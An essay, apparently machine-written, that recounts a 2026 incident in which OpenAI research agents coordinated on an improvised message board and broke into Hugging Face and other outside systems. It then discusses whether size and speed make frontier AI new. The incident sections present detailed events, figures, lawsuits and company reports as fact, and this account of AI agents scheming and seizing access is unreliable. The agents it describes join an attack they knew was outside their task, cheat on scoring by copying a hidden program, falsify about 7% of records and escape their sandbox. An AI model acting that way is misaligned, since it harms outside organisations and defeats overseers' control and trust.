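Investigators disagree somewhat about what the agents wanted. ("Wanted" and "expected" are shorthand here for what the agents wrote in their reasoning and then did.) OpenAI thinks they were mainly looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think most of them wanted to learn how the scoring program worked, since many were already sure that their task was impossible. Many also had the answer they needed to submit, but they had obtained it by a shortcut and expected the scoring program to check for that. OpenAI's version of the program made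 no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's inquiry said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). However, the agents recognised that they were going beyond their task. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been using the board for some hours before the attack soon joined in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that wrote that it should not harm real systems, then carried on when another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others refused, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

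OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

### Other incidents

Other companies had similar trouble. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests it had set up wrongly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Meta also found that its systems had hacked into places they should not have.

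California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the complaint, the company told state investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had disclosed only 27 incidents publicly. IBTimes UK points out that the figure does not mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the claims. The complaint lists Australian government websites among the systems involved. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that the complaint also describes unauthorised access to foreign government databases holding sensitive health information. If so, the harm could reach people who have never dealt with an AI company.

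### An accident of Perrow's kind?

Much of the Hugging Face incident resembles accidents described in studies of industry. A service that supplied software connected environments that OpenAI believed were separate, much as a shared pipe can connect parts of a plant that engineers thought were independent. The test contained tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI had tools for monitoring its models' written reasoning but did not run them on these tests.

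People also missed warnings. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using a message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the same kind of test, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' activity broke the software service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the board, but the leaders handling the problem did not understand what the board had been for. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board a day later.

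This fits Perrow's idea of complex interactions well, but the incident was not tightly coupled. OpenAI had weeks of warnings, and then three days between the new message board and the attack on Hugging Face, while the traders' supervisors in 2010 had minutes to react. OpenAI believes that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Its staff lacked information that the company had or could easily have collected, which makes the incident more like the sinking of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, with the sloppiness behind it, than like Three Mile Island.

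California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, goes further and calls the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth before safety. He is suing the company, so he has a strong incentive to say this. But if he is right, the incident was not a normal accident, because Perrow reserved that term for accidents that careful staff could not have prevented.

### Conduct that no earlier machine could have produced?

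When OpenAI closed the gaps it knew about, its agents found others within days. A stuck valve can make an accident worse, but it cannot respond to a repair by finding another way to let the water out. The agents also divided the work, recruited helpers and argued about tactics. OpenAI calls this the "first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization".

Searching for gaps changes the arithmetic of safety. Engineers often protect a dangerous system with several barriers, on the assumption that all of them are unlikely to fail at once. Let n be the number of barriers, p the chance that one attempt gets past any given barrier, and k the number of attempts at each. If the attempts are independent, and the agents keep whatever ground they gain, then:

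chance of passing every barrier = (1 − (1 − p)^k)^n

If there are three barriers and a 1% chance of getting through each, a random fault has a one-in-a-million chance of getting through all three. An agent that can try each barrier 100 times has about a 25% chance. OpenAI now recommends several overlapping and independent controls, which is sensible, but such controls work much better if someone notices the first few attempts and prevents the rest.

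Human hackers also search for gaps, and companies have defended themselves against them for decades. But in this incident the intruder was the company's own test equipment, and no person had told it to break in anywhere.

Even so, much of the responsibility lies with OpenAI's training. During training, one agent found a hidden program that it was supposed to recreate, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that such cheating became more common over the training that produced the research model. It also trains models to work together through an official tool, and thinks they extended the habit to unofficial channels. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, citing Fortune, reports that Brad Knox of the University of Texas and two co-authors examined the scoring and found that an agent got the same failing mark whether it admitted defeat or was caught cheating. It therefore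 had nothing to lose by cheating, and the bank's employees were in a similar position.

OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first treated the incident mainly as a security problem, and later came to see it as a case of models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

| Fact | Read as an organisational accident | Read as the system's conduct |
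|---|---|---|
| Warnings from May to July did not stop the tests | The information did not reach people who would have acted on it | Explains little |
| 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the 22% that no model had solved | OpenAI had set a faulty test | The agents went looking for another way instead of reporting failure |
| The agents had a new board a day after testing resumed | The repair was incomplete | The agents searched for a replacement |
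| Agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, then joined it | Explains little | They recognised a limit and went past it |
| Some agents refused | Explains little | Agents built on the same models did not all act alike |

A task that no model had solved was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as one that at least one model had solved. Better test design would probably have prevented much of the trouble. But flawed tests do not usually lead test-takers to break into another company, so explaining the break-in requires looking at the agents as well as the test.

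### Evidence that would separate the readings

To separate the effects of the agents from those of their surroundings, researchers would have to vary one and keep the other fixed. They could give the same model solvable tasks under close supervision, and put other models into the faulty environment. OpenAI has done part of this. In some of its experiments, using ChatGPT's instructions and software reduced the agents' tendency to break into systems during the test more than a hundredfold. This supports the accident reading, although OpenAI was evaluating its own agents. The remaining misbehavior still matters when many agents are running. If one agent in ten misbehaved before a hundredfold fall, ten in every 10,000 would afterwards.

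Whether incidents recur is also evidence about their cause. If they stop once OpenAI closes the gaps, the gaps were probably the main cause. If similar incidents keep happening in environments that different people built in different ways, the cause is more likely to lie in the agents. The record so far favours the second explanation. Wijk and colleagues mention improvised message boards in incidents with other companies' agents. On 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent got out of its environment during a training run and used an outside chatbot. Yet the leading companies train their models in similar ways and under similar pressure, so the repeated incidents could still come from an organisational failure shared across the industry.

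The best evidence would come from the training. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to ask whether misconduct can be traced to particular training runs, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's remedies would remove the cause. Wijk and colleagues could not do this at OpenAI, which had agreed to an inquiry that left out how the behaviour arose. They could not question the research model either, because OpenAI had closed off access to it. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had powered some of the attackers, to analyse it. They admit that the model may have misled them.

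Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) write in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* that risks can build up across a model's tools and the organisations around it. That fits this case better than looking only at the organisations or only at the agents' conduct, because the organisational account explains why the agents had so long to act but not what they did in that time.

### Developers could still stop

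OpenAI could shut the agents down once it knew about them, and nothing they did prevented it. However, on 29 July the company found that it had missed one version of the research model, which was still running. After the incident on 20 September, OpenAI also paused other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). A few days later it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

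This roughly matches what Kulveit expected if deceptive ability grows continuously, with clumsy deceivers appearing before competent ones. The agents tried to fool a check that did not exist, and they wrote down their plans where investigators could read them. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the records examined. All the examples the researchers found were small, obvious trials, but they could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

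Stopping a system still depends on somebody noticing and acting quickly. According to California's complaint, OpenAI detected the agent within minutes on 20 September but let the run continue for another two hours before people stepped in. Stopping also requires a willingness to lose time and money, which is why the political argument over whether rivals would also slow down matters so much.

Control also depends on who holds copies of the model. OpenAI could lock away its research model because, as far as anyone has reported, no one outside the company had it. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon. The developer of an open-source model cannot switch off the copies that other people have downloaded.

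## Why size alone does not settle the question

Frontier AI is large in more ways than the number of downloaded copies. Developers train the models on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes, and one data centre can use as much electricity as a city. Both sides of the dispute appeal to this scale. One side argues that frontier AI is not new because it is only a larger version of what came before, while the other argues that it is so much larger that it must be new.

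The physicist Philip Anderson ended "More Is Different" (1972) with a conversation set in 1920s Paris. Fitzgerald says that the rich are different from us, and Hemingway answers that yes, they have more money, but neither gives a reason.

Arguing that AI is not new because it is only larger assumes that growth never changes what kind of thing something is, but cooling water by one more degree can turn it to ice. Arguing that AI must be new because it is so much larger assumes that a big enough increase always changes the kind, but the *Great Eastern* was still a ship despite being 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size.

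A more modest premise would also be enough, either that nothing important changes between the size of earlier technologies and the size of frontier AI, or that something does. But such a premise is about a particular subject, such as ships, water or language models, and needs its own evidence. Latour's view that societies differ only in size lacks the same kind of support.

### A giant's legs and a flea's jump

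J. B. S. Haldane, a British biologist, worked out some of what changes with size in *On Being the Right Size*, an essay that Harper's Magazine published in March 1926. He imagines a giant sixty feet tall with the same proportions as a man:

| | Man | Giant |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 1 | 10 |
| Cross-section of the thigh bone | 1 | 100 |
| Weight | 1 | 1,000 |
| Weight on each square inch of bone | 1 | 10 |

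If an animal's length, width and thickness all grow by a factor of L, its areas grow by L² and its weight by L³, so the load on each square inch of bone grows by L. A human thigh bone breaks under about ten times a person's weight, so the sixty-foot giant would break his legs whenever he took a step. His legs fail because weight grows faster than bone area, even though every quantity in the table changes smoothly between six feet and sixty.

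Large animals have a different shape from small ones. A gazelle the size of a rhinoceros would need legs as short and thick as a rhinoceros's. Size also affects how animals breathe. A microscopic worm can absorb all its oxygen through its skin, but a worm of the same shape and ten times as long would need a thousand times as much oxygen and have only a hundred times as much skin. Bigger animals therefore have gills or lungs, and Haldane concludes that they are more complicated because they are larger, not the other way round.

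Some things, such as how high an animal can jump, hardly change with size. The energy an animal needs to reach a given height is proportional to its weight, but so is the muscle that supplies the energy, and the two cancel out. A flea jumps about two feet and a man about five. Haldane complains that people still believe a flea as large as a man could jump a thousand feet, which is about 200 times as high as a man can jump.

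Haldane extends the argument to institutions, where it is weaker. Greek philosophers thought a democracy could be no larger than a small city, because all the citizens had to hear the speakers and vote. Representative government removed that limit, and Haldane thought broadcasting might bring back something like the Greek form. He also thought that Henry Ford could run Andorra as a single business, but that a fully socialised British Empire was about as likely as an elephant turning somersaults. He does not say what in an empire corresponds to the cross-section of a bone, so his claim about the empire is little more than a comparison.

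For the Greek assembly, the missing quantity is time. The total time needed for speeches grows with the number of citizens, while the length of the day stays fixed. If 500 citizens each speak for five minutes, they need about 42 hours, which they could spread over a week. If 50,000 citizens do the same, they need almost six months, even if they speak day and night.

### What Anderson added

Haldane's giant breaks his legs for reasons anyone can work out beforehand. Anderson was interested in changes that are much harder to foresee. He accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that knowing them is enough to work out how large collections of particles behave.

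Anderson began with ammonia, a molecule shaped like a low pyramid, with one nitrogen atom on top of three hydrogen atoms. The nitrogen atom can slip through to the other side, turning the pyramid inside out about thirty billion times a second. Quantum mechanics allows heavier molecules such as phosphorus trifluoride to do the same, but nobody had observed it in that molecule. A sugar molecule has about forty atoms and can exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form. Living things make only one of these forms, and Anderson says it never turns into the other. A chemist can treat ammonia as an even mixture of its two forms, but would make serious mistakes by treating sugar that way.

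Crystals and superconductors, which carry current without resistance, are stronger examples. Anderson points out that physicists had all the laws they needed to explain superconductivity thirty years before anyone explained it. Materials like these go through phase transitions, as water does when it freezes. Mathematically, a phase transition is perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large system. In real matter, it is extremely steep but still continuous. So a difference in kind does not require a true step like the one Kulveit drew, and evidence that AI progress is continuous does not show that nothing new has appeared.

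Anderson's argument shows that new kinds of behavior can appear as systems grow larger and more complex, but not that they always do. He warned that there might be no useful parallel between how complexity arises in simple physical systems and how it arises in biology and culture. A heap of sand, like a language model, contains an enormous number of simple parts, so the number of parts alone can't show that language models are a break with earlier technology.

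### Tokyo and Hiroshima

Nuclear weapons are the usual example of a technology so much more powerful than what came before that it must be new. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, an official study of what Allied bombing had achieved, investigated in Japan after the war. One of its reports, *The Effects of Atomic Bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki* (reproduced on the website Atomic Archive), compares Hiroshima with the most destructive ordinary air raid on Japan. I added the atomic bomb's weight to the table and calculated the last row.

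| | Tokyo, 9–10 March 1945 | Hiroshima, 6 August 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 279 | 1 |
| Bombs | 1,667 tons | One bomb of nearly 5 tons |
| Killed or missing | 83,600 | 70,000 to 80,000 |
| Square miles destroyed | 15.8 | 4.7 |
| Deaths per square mile destroyed | 5,300 | 15,000 |
| Deaths per aircraft | 300 | 70,000 to 80,000 |

Early estimates put the death toll at Hiroshima no higher than that of an earlier raid on Tokyo. Later estimates are higher for both cities, at around 100,000 for Tokyo and 140,000 for Hiroshima by the end of 1945, but they are still of the same order. What had no precedent was that a single aircraft dropped the bomb that did this. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that doing the same harm to Hiroshima with ordinary bombers would have taken 210 of them, carrying 2,100 tons of bombs.

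That figure looks low for a bomb then estimated at 20,000 tons of TNT. Haldane's arithmetic explains much of the gap. A blast spreads in three dimensions over a city that is roughly flat, so the area of damage grows roughly as the energy to the power of 2/3. A bomb with 1,000 times the energy reaches ten times as far and flattens a hundred times the area. By this rule, a single 20,000-ton charge does as much blast damage as about 740 one-ton charges spread evenly over a city. The rest of the energy goes into the sky or into destroying the centre many times over. The Survey's estimate is higher partly because the atomic bomb also started fires and killed people with radiation.

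The atomic bomb was even weaker than an ordinary bomb in peak pressure on the ground. It exploded high in the air, and the blast pressure everywhere in Hiroshima and Nagasaki stayed below what a 100-pound bomb produces within about 18 feet of where it lands. But the pressure lasted much longer and covered several square miles, so it pushed over whole buildings where a small bomb would have punched a hole in a wall.

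AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gives the most extreme results in both directions. In energy per kilogram, the first bombs were about 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend. In cost, they may not have been an improvement at all:

| Explosive | Cost for the energy of one ton of TNT (2014 dollars) |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
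| Atomic bomb, 1946, cost of one more bomb | $16,800 |
| Atomic bomb, 1946, with development costs | $111,000 |

AI Impacts calls this evidence weak, and the figures for ordinary explosives leave out the rest of the bomb. They also leave out the energy that a single large explosion wastes. An additional atomic bomb cost about $335 million and replaced 2,100 tons of ordinary bombs, or about $160,000 a ton, but it needed one crew over the target instead of 210.

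The atomic bomb also had a minimum size because volume grows faster than surface area, which is the same reason a large worm needs gills. Neutrons sustain a chain reaction by splitting atoms throughout a lump of uranium, but they escape through its surface, so a small lump loses too many of them. If each split atom leads on average to 0.99 further splits, the reaction dies out. If it leads to 1.01, the reaction grows about 145-fold in 500 rounds. A tiny difference in size therefore determines whether the metal only warms up or explodes. Yet AI Impacts attributes the jump in power per kilogram not to this threshold but to the far greater energy in atomic nuclei than in chemical bonds. Grace (2015) compares a product with a minimum size to toothpaste sold only by the bucket. People would probably still buy it, so governments' willingness to pay for such large bombs is weak evidence of whether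 they were good value.

### Blackett against Brodie

The British physicist Patrick Blackett argued for continuity between atomic bombs and earlier weapons in *Military and Political Consequences of Atomic Energy* (1948). According to *Russia and the Bomb* (1948), The Spectator's review of the book, he reasoned that atomic bombs were not an altogether different order of weapon and so did not demand a drastically new political treatment.

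Blackett had a serious case. The Allies had dropped 1.36 million tons of bombs inside Germany's borders, yet Germany's armies fought on until Allied troops had overrun the country. At 2,100 tons of conventional bombs for each atomic bomb, that campaign was equivalent to about 650 Hiroshima bombs. According to a source that AI Impacts cites, the United States had built nine atomic bombs by the end of its 1946 tests and had four left. Torrey's *Letters on Blackett's book* contrasts Blackett's belief that a war with the Soviet Union would take thousands of atomic bombs with New York Times reporter William Laurence's view that fifty would be enough.

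Haldane himself reviewed the book and praised it highly. He argued that the bomb would not be decisive against the Soviet Union or the United States, because bombers would have to cross hundreds of miles of territory where radar could detect them and fighters could attack them. He thought the same bomb could be decisive against Britain, which was smaller and more crowded and left defenders less room to intercept an attack.

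After the bombing of Hiroshima, some air force officers told reporters that two days of routine bombing could have destroyed the city just as well. The strategist Bernard Brodie agreed, but argued in *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946) that it mattered a great deal whether a country needed 500 bomber flights to destroy a city or one.

Brodie's best example was Britain's defence against the V-1, a German flying bomb. On 28 August 1944, the British shot down 97 of the 101 that approached, and only four reached London. Brodie remarked that if those four had carried atomic bombs, the survivors would not have thought the record a good one.

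Suppose the defenders against a raid like the one on Tokyo shoot down nine bombers in ten. With ordinary bombs, 28 of 279 bombers get through, and the attacker loses 251 aircraft to drop about 170 tons. No air force could keep that up, so the defenders have won. If every bomber carries an atomic bomb, the 28 that get through could destroy 28 cities. Even a force of ten would have a 65% chance of getting at least one bomber through. Shooting down nine bombers in ten is enough to defeat a conventional air campaign, but it no longer protects a city when the bombers carry atomic bombs.

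Blackett and Brodie were therefore comparing different things. Blackett counted the bombs needed to match an earlier campaign, and because the American stockpile held four bombs, his count was the better guide to the next year or two. Brodie was right that even a good defence would not save a city once an enemy had enough bombs. The Survey combined parts of both views. It found that many of the old yardsticks no longer applied but that more basic principles, such as the need to control the air, still did. It also said it would be rash to promise that no enemy aircraft would ever get through.

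*The Bomb and Blackett* accuses Blackett of letting his political sympathies warp his reasoning and of suppressing facts. That may be fair, but it does not refute his arithmetic. Scientific American's *A U. S. Physicist's Reply to Professor Blackett* makes a better objection to his strategic assumptions, arguing that an enemy might not repeat the long campaign against Germany and could win with a sudden air attack on military targets. Hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles later made Blackett's estimates obsolete, and by then Morgenthau and Herz were asking what else had failed besides air defence.

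### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected cases of what they called emergence, where larger models have abilities that smaller ones lack and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On one set of simple arithmetic problems, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until they had about 13 billion parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training), while Google's LaMDA models did so until they had 68 billion. The two families gained the same ability at very different sizes, so even in these cases size was not the only thing that mattered.

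Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, traced many of these jumps to the way researchers scored the answers. The arithmetic is the same as for the twenty-step puzzle, with tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces one at a time, in place of steps. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, a 20-token answer is completely right with probability p^20:

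| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of tokens right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 16 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 18 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 82% |

The apparent jump occurs at a higher per-token accuracy, p, when answers are longer. A model gets half its five-token answers right once p reaches 0.87, but p must reach 0.993 before it gets half its 100-token answers right.

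Small tests make the jump look even sharper. When p is 0.80, a model that answers 50 questions has a 56% chance of getting none completely right, and a researcher could easily conclude that it lacks the ability altogether.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on arithmetic. When they scored GPT-3 models by how far each answer was from the correct one, the sudden gains became smooth. When they used many more questions, even the smaller models did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the abilities people had called emergent in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. They then deliberately produced similar "emergent" abilities in image-recognition models by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

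### What the scoring rule leaves unexplained

Schaeffer and colleagues removed the best reason for thinking that these abilities appear without gradual improvement beforehand, but they did not show that the jumps are unimportant. If someone asks a model to copy a 20-digit account number for a bank transfer, 19 correct digits are no better than none, so the score that matters to the customer is the one that gives no partial credit.

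Scoring does not explain every case either. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by how well they predict text instead of by their size. On some tasks, the models did no better than guessing until their text predictions reached a certain quality, and then their performance on those tasks improved. This pattern remained when the researchers used a smooth score.

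Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) object in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that a jump in results also reveals little about what has changed inside a model. In the study of complex systems, they argue, emergence means that a system has organised itself so that a much shorter description captures what it does. For example, an engineer can use a gas's temperature, pressure and volume to predict how it will push a piston, without tracking individual molecules. By this standard, whether test scores rise suddenly or gradually does not settle whether emergence has occurred. Researchers would have to look inside the model for a new and simpler organisation.

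*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports something close to this in a very small model. The researchers trained it to add numbers that wrap around at 113, as hours wrap around at 12. At first it memorised the answers to its training examples and failed on everything else. Much later in training, its score on new examples rose abruptly. The researchers found that it was now turning the numbers into rotations around a circle and adding the angles, and that this method had been forming gradually since well before the score rose.

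The model's results jumped while its internal machinery changed smoothly, and it ended up with a different kind of method. A procedure for adding can answer questions that are missing from a table of memorised sums. The change came from longer training, not greater size, and nobody can yet trace the workings of a frontier model this completely. But the case shows that a model can acquire a different kind of method even when gradual internal changes explain the jump in its results.

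Krakauer and colleagues also separate emergent abilities from emergent intelligence, which they associate with doing more with less. A child who has understood multiplication from a few examples can use it on numbers she has never seen, with very little energy. Large models usually gain abilities by using more text and more chips. On this view, the size of frontier models could even count against their intelligence, though we can't infer from this how much they can do.

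### When a relation fails

In these cases, a difference of degree becomes a difference in kind when a relation that held at smaller sizes stops holding, such as the relation between bone and weight, or between a city's defences and its safety.

| Case | What held at the smaller size | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Haldane's giant | Legs of human shape can carry the body | Weight outgrew bone |
| Sugar | Each molecule keeps switching between its two forms | The switch became too slow ever to matter |
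| Greek assembly | Every citizen can speak before a vote | Speaking time outgrew the day |
| Atomic raid | Stopping most of the bombers saves the city | One bomber became enough |
| *Great Eastern* | Some dry dock in the country can take the ship | The ship outgrew the docks |

The test needs some care, because almost any growth breaks some relation. The *Great Eastern* broke a fairly unremarkable one, which its owners could have restored with a bigger dock of the usual design. Slightly thicker bones would not be enough for the giant, because they would add weight that also needs support, and he would end up with the proportions of a rhinoceros. If people can restore a relation with more of the same, that suggests a difference of degree. If they have to change the form of the thing, as citizens did when they began electing representatives, the case for a difference in kind is much stronger.

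Anyone using the test also has to name the relation beforehand. Otherwise, people can always find something that has changed, or something that hasn't, to support the view of AI they already prefer. The test applies only to arguments from size. It doesn't apply to penicillin, for example, which differed from the older syphilis drug because of where it came from, regardless of quantity.

For frontier AI, the relation with the most at stake may be how much governments and companies need people's work, but supervision is easier to quantify. The 1,200 agents that used the message board in July 2026 left more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. At half a minute each, five people reading at a time, in shifts around the clock, could have kept up. But 1,200 agents can form about 720,000 pairs, and ten times as many agents can form about a hundred times as many pairs. If messages grew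 in proportion to pairs, OpenAI would then need almost 500 people reading at any moment. It could hire them or have other models do the reading. Using models would change the form of supervision, and people would have to trust the models that read for them.

### Three years to pass a law

Speed can break a relation as well as size can, because growth that seems gradual to an engineer may be over before a legislature responds. If a quantity doubles every d months and a response takes r months, the quantity grows by a factor of 2^(r/d) before the response arrives. The two doubling times below are close to METR's long-run trend and to later, faster estimates of it.

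| Response | Time needed | Growth if it doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency order | 1 month | 1.1-fold | 1.2-fold |
| New rule from an existing agency | 1 year | 3.3-fold | 8-fold |
| New statute | 3 years | 35-fold | 512-fold |

Suppose legislators start work on a bill when the best models can complete tasks that take a person an hour. By the time the law takes effect three years later, the models could complete tasks of about 35 hours (nearly a working week) at the slower rate, or 512 hours (about three months' work) at the faster rate. The law would then apply to a different technology from the one discussed in the hearings. Passing the law sooner would help a great deal, because halving the time reduces the growth to its square root. If the law took eighteen months, task length would grow 23-fold at the faster rate instead of 512-fold.

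Frontier AI changes substantially between the time a law is drafted and the time it takes effect, but the law may still work. A British act of 1865 limited engines on country roads to four miles an hour. Cars made that limit absurd, but the duty to drive with reasonable care has survived every improvement in cars since. A law that makes companies pay for the harm their AI agents cause could likewise work whether the agents' tasks take an hour or three months.

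Legislators can also leave numerical thresholds to a body that can change them faster. The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT between those dates, and negotiators added rules for general-purpose models before they finished the act. Under those rules, regulators presume that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the Commission can change that figure without a new statute.

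Some of the growth in the length of tasks that models can complete may not matter to the law, because the harm a model does may hardly depend on that length. A fraudulent letter written by a model can ruin a pensioner whether it would have taken a skilled person a minute or a month to write.

To show that law fails, someone would have to name a duty and explain why courts or regulators could no longer enforce it. For example, nobody might be able to establish who was responsible for an agent's actions, or the only company worth suing might have assets far smaller than the damage. The strongest case would be harm that became irreversible before anyone with the authority to intervene learned of it. Even a model that doubled in ability only every ten years could cause such harm if it acted within minutes and its overseers met once a month.
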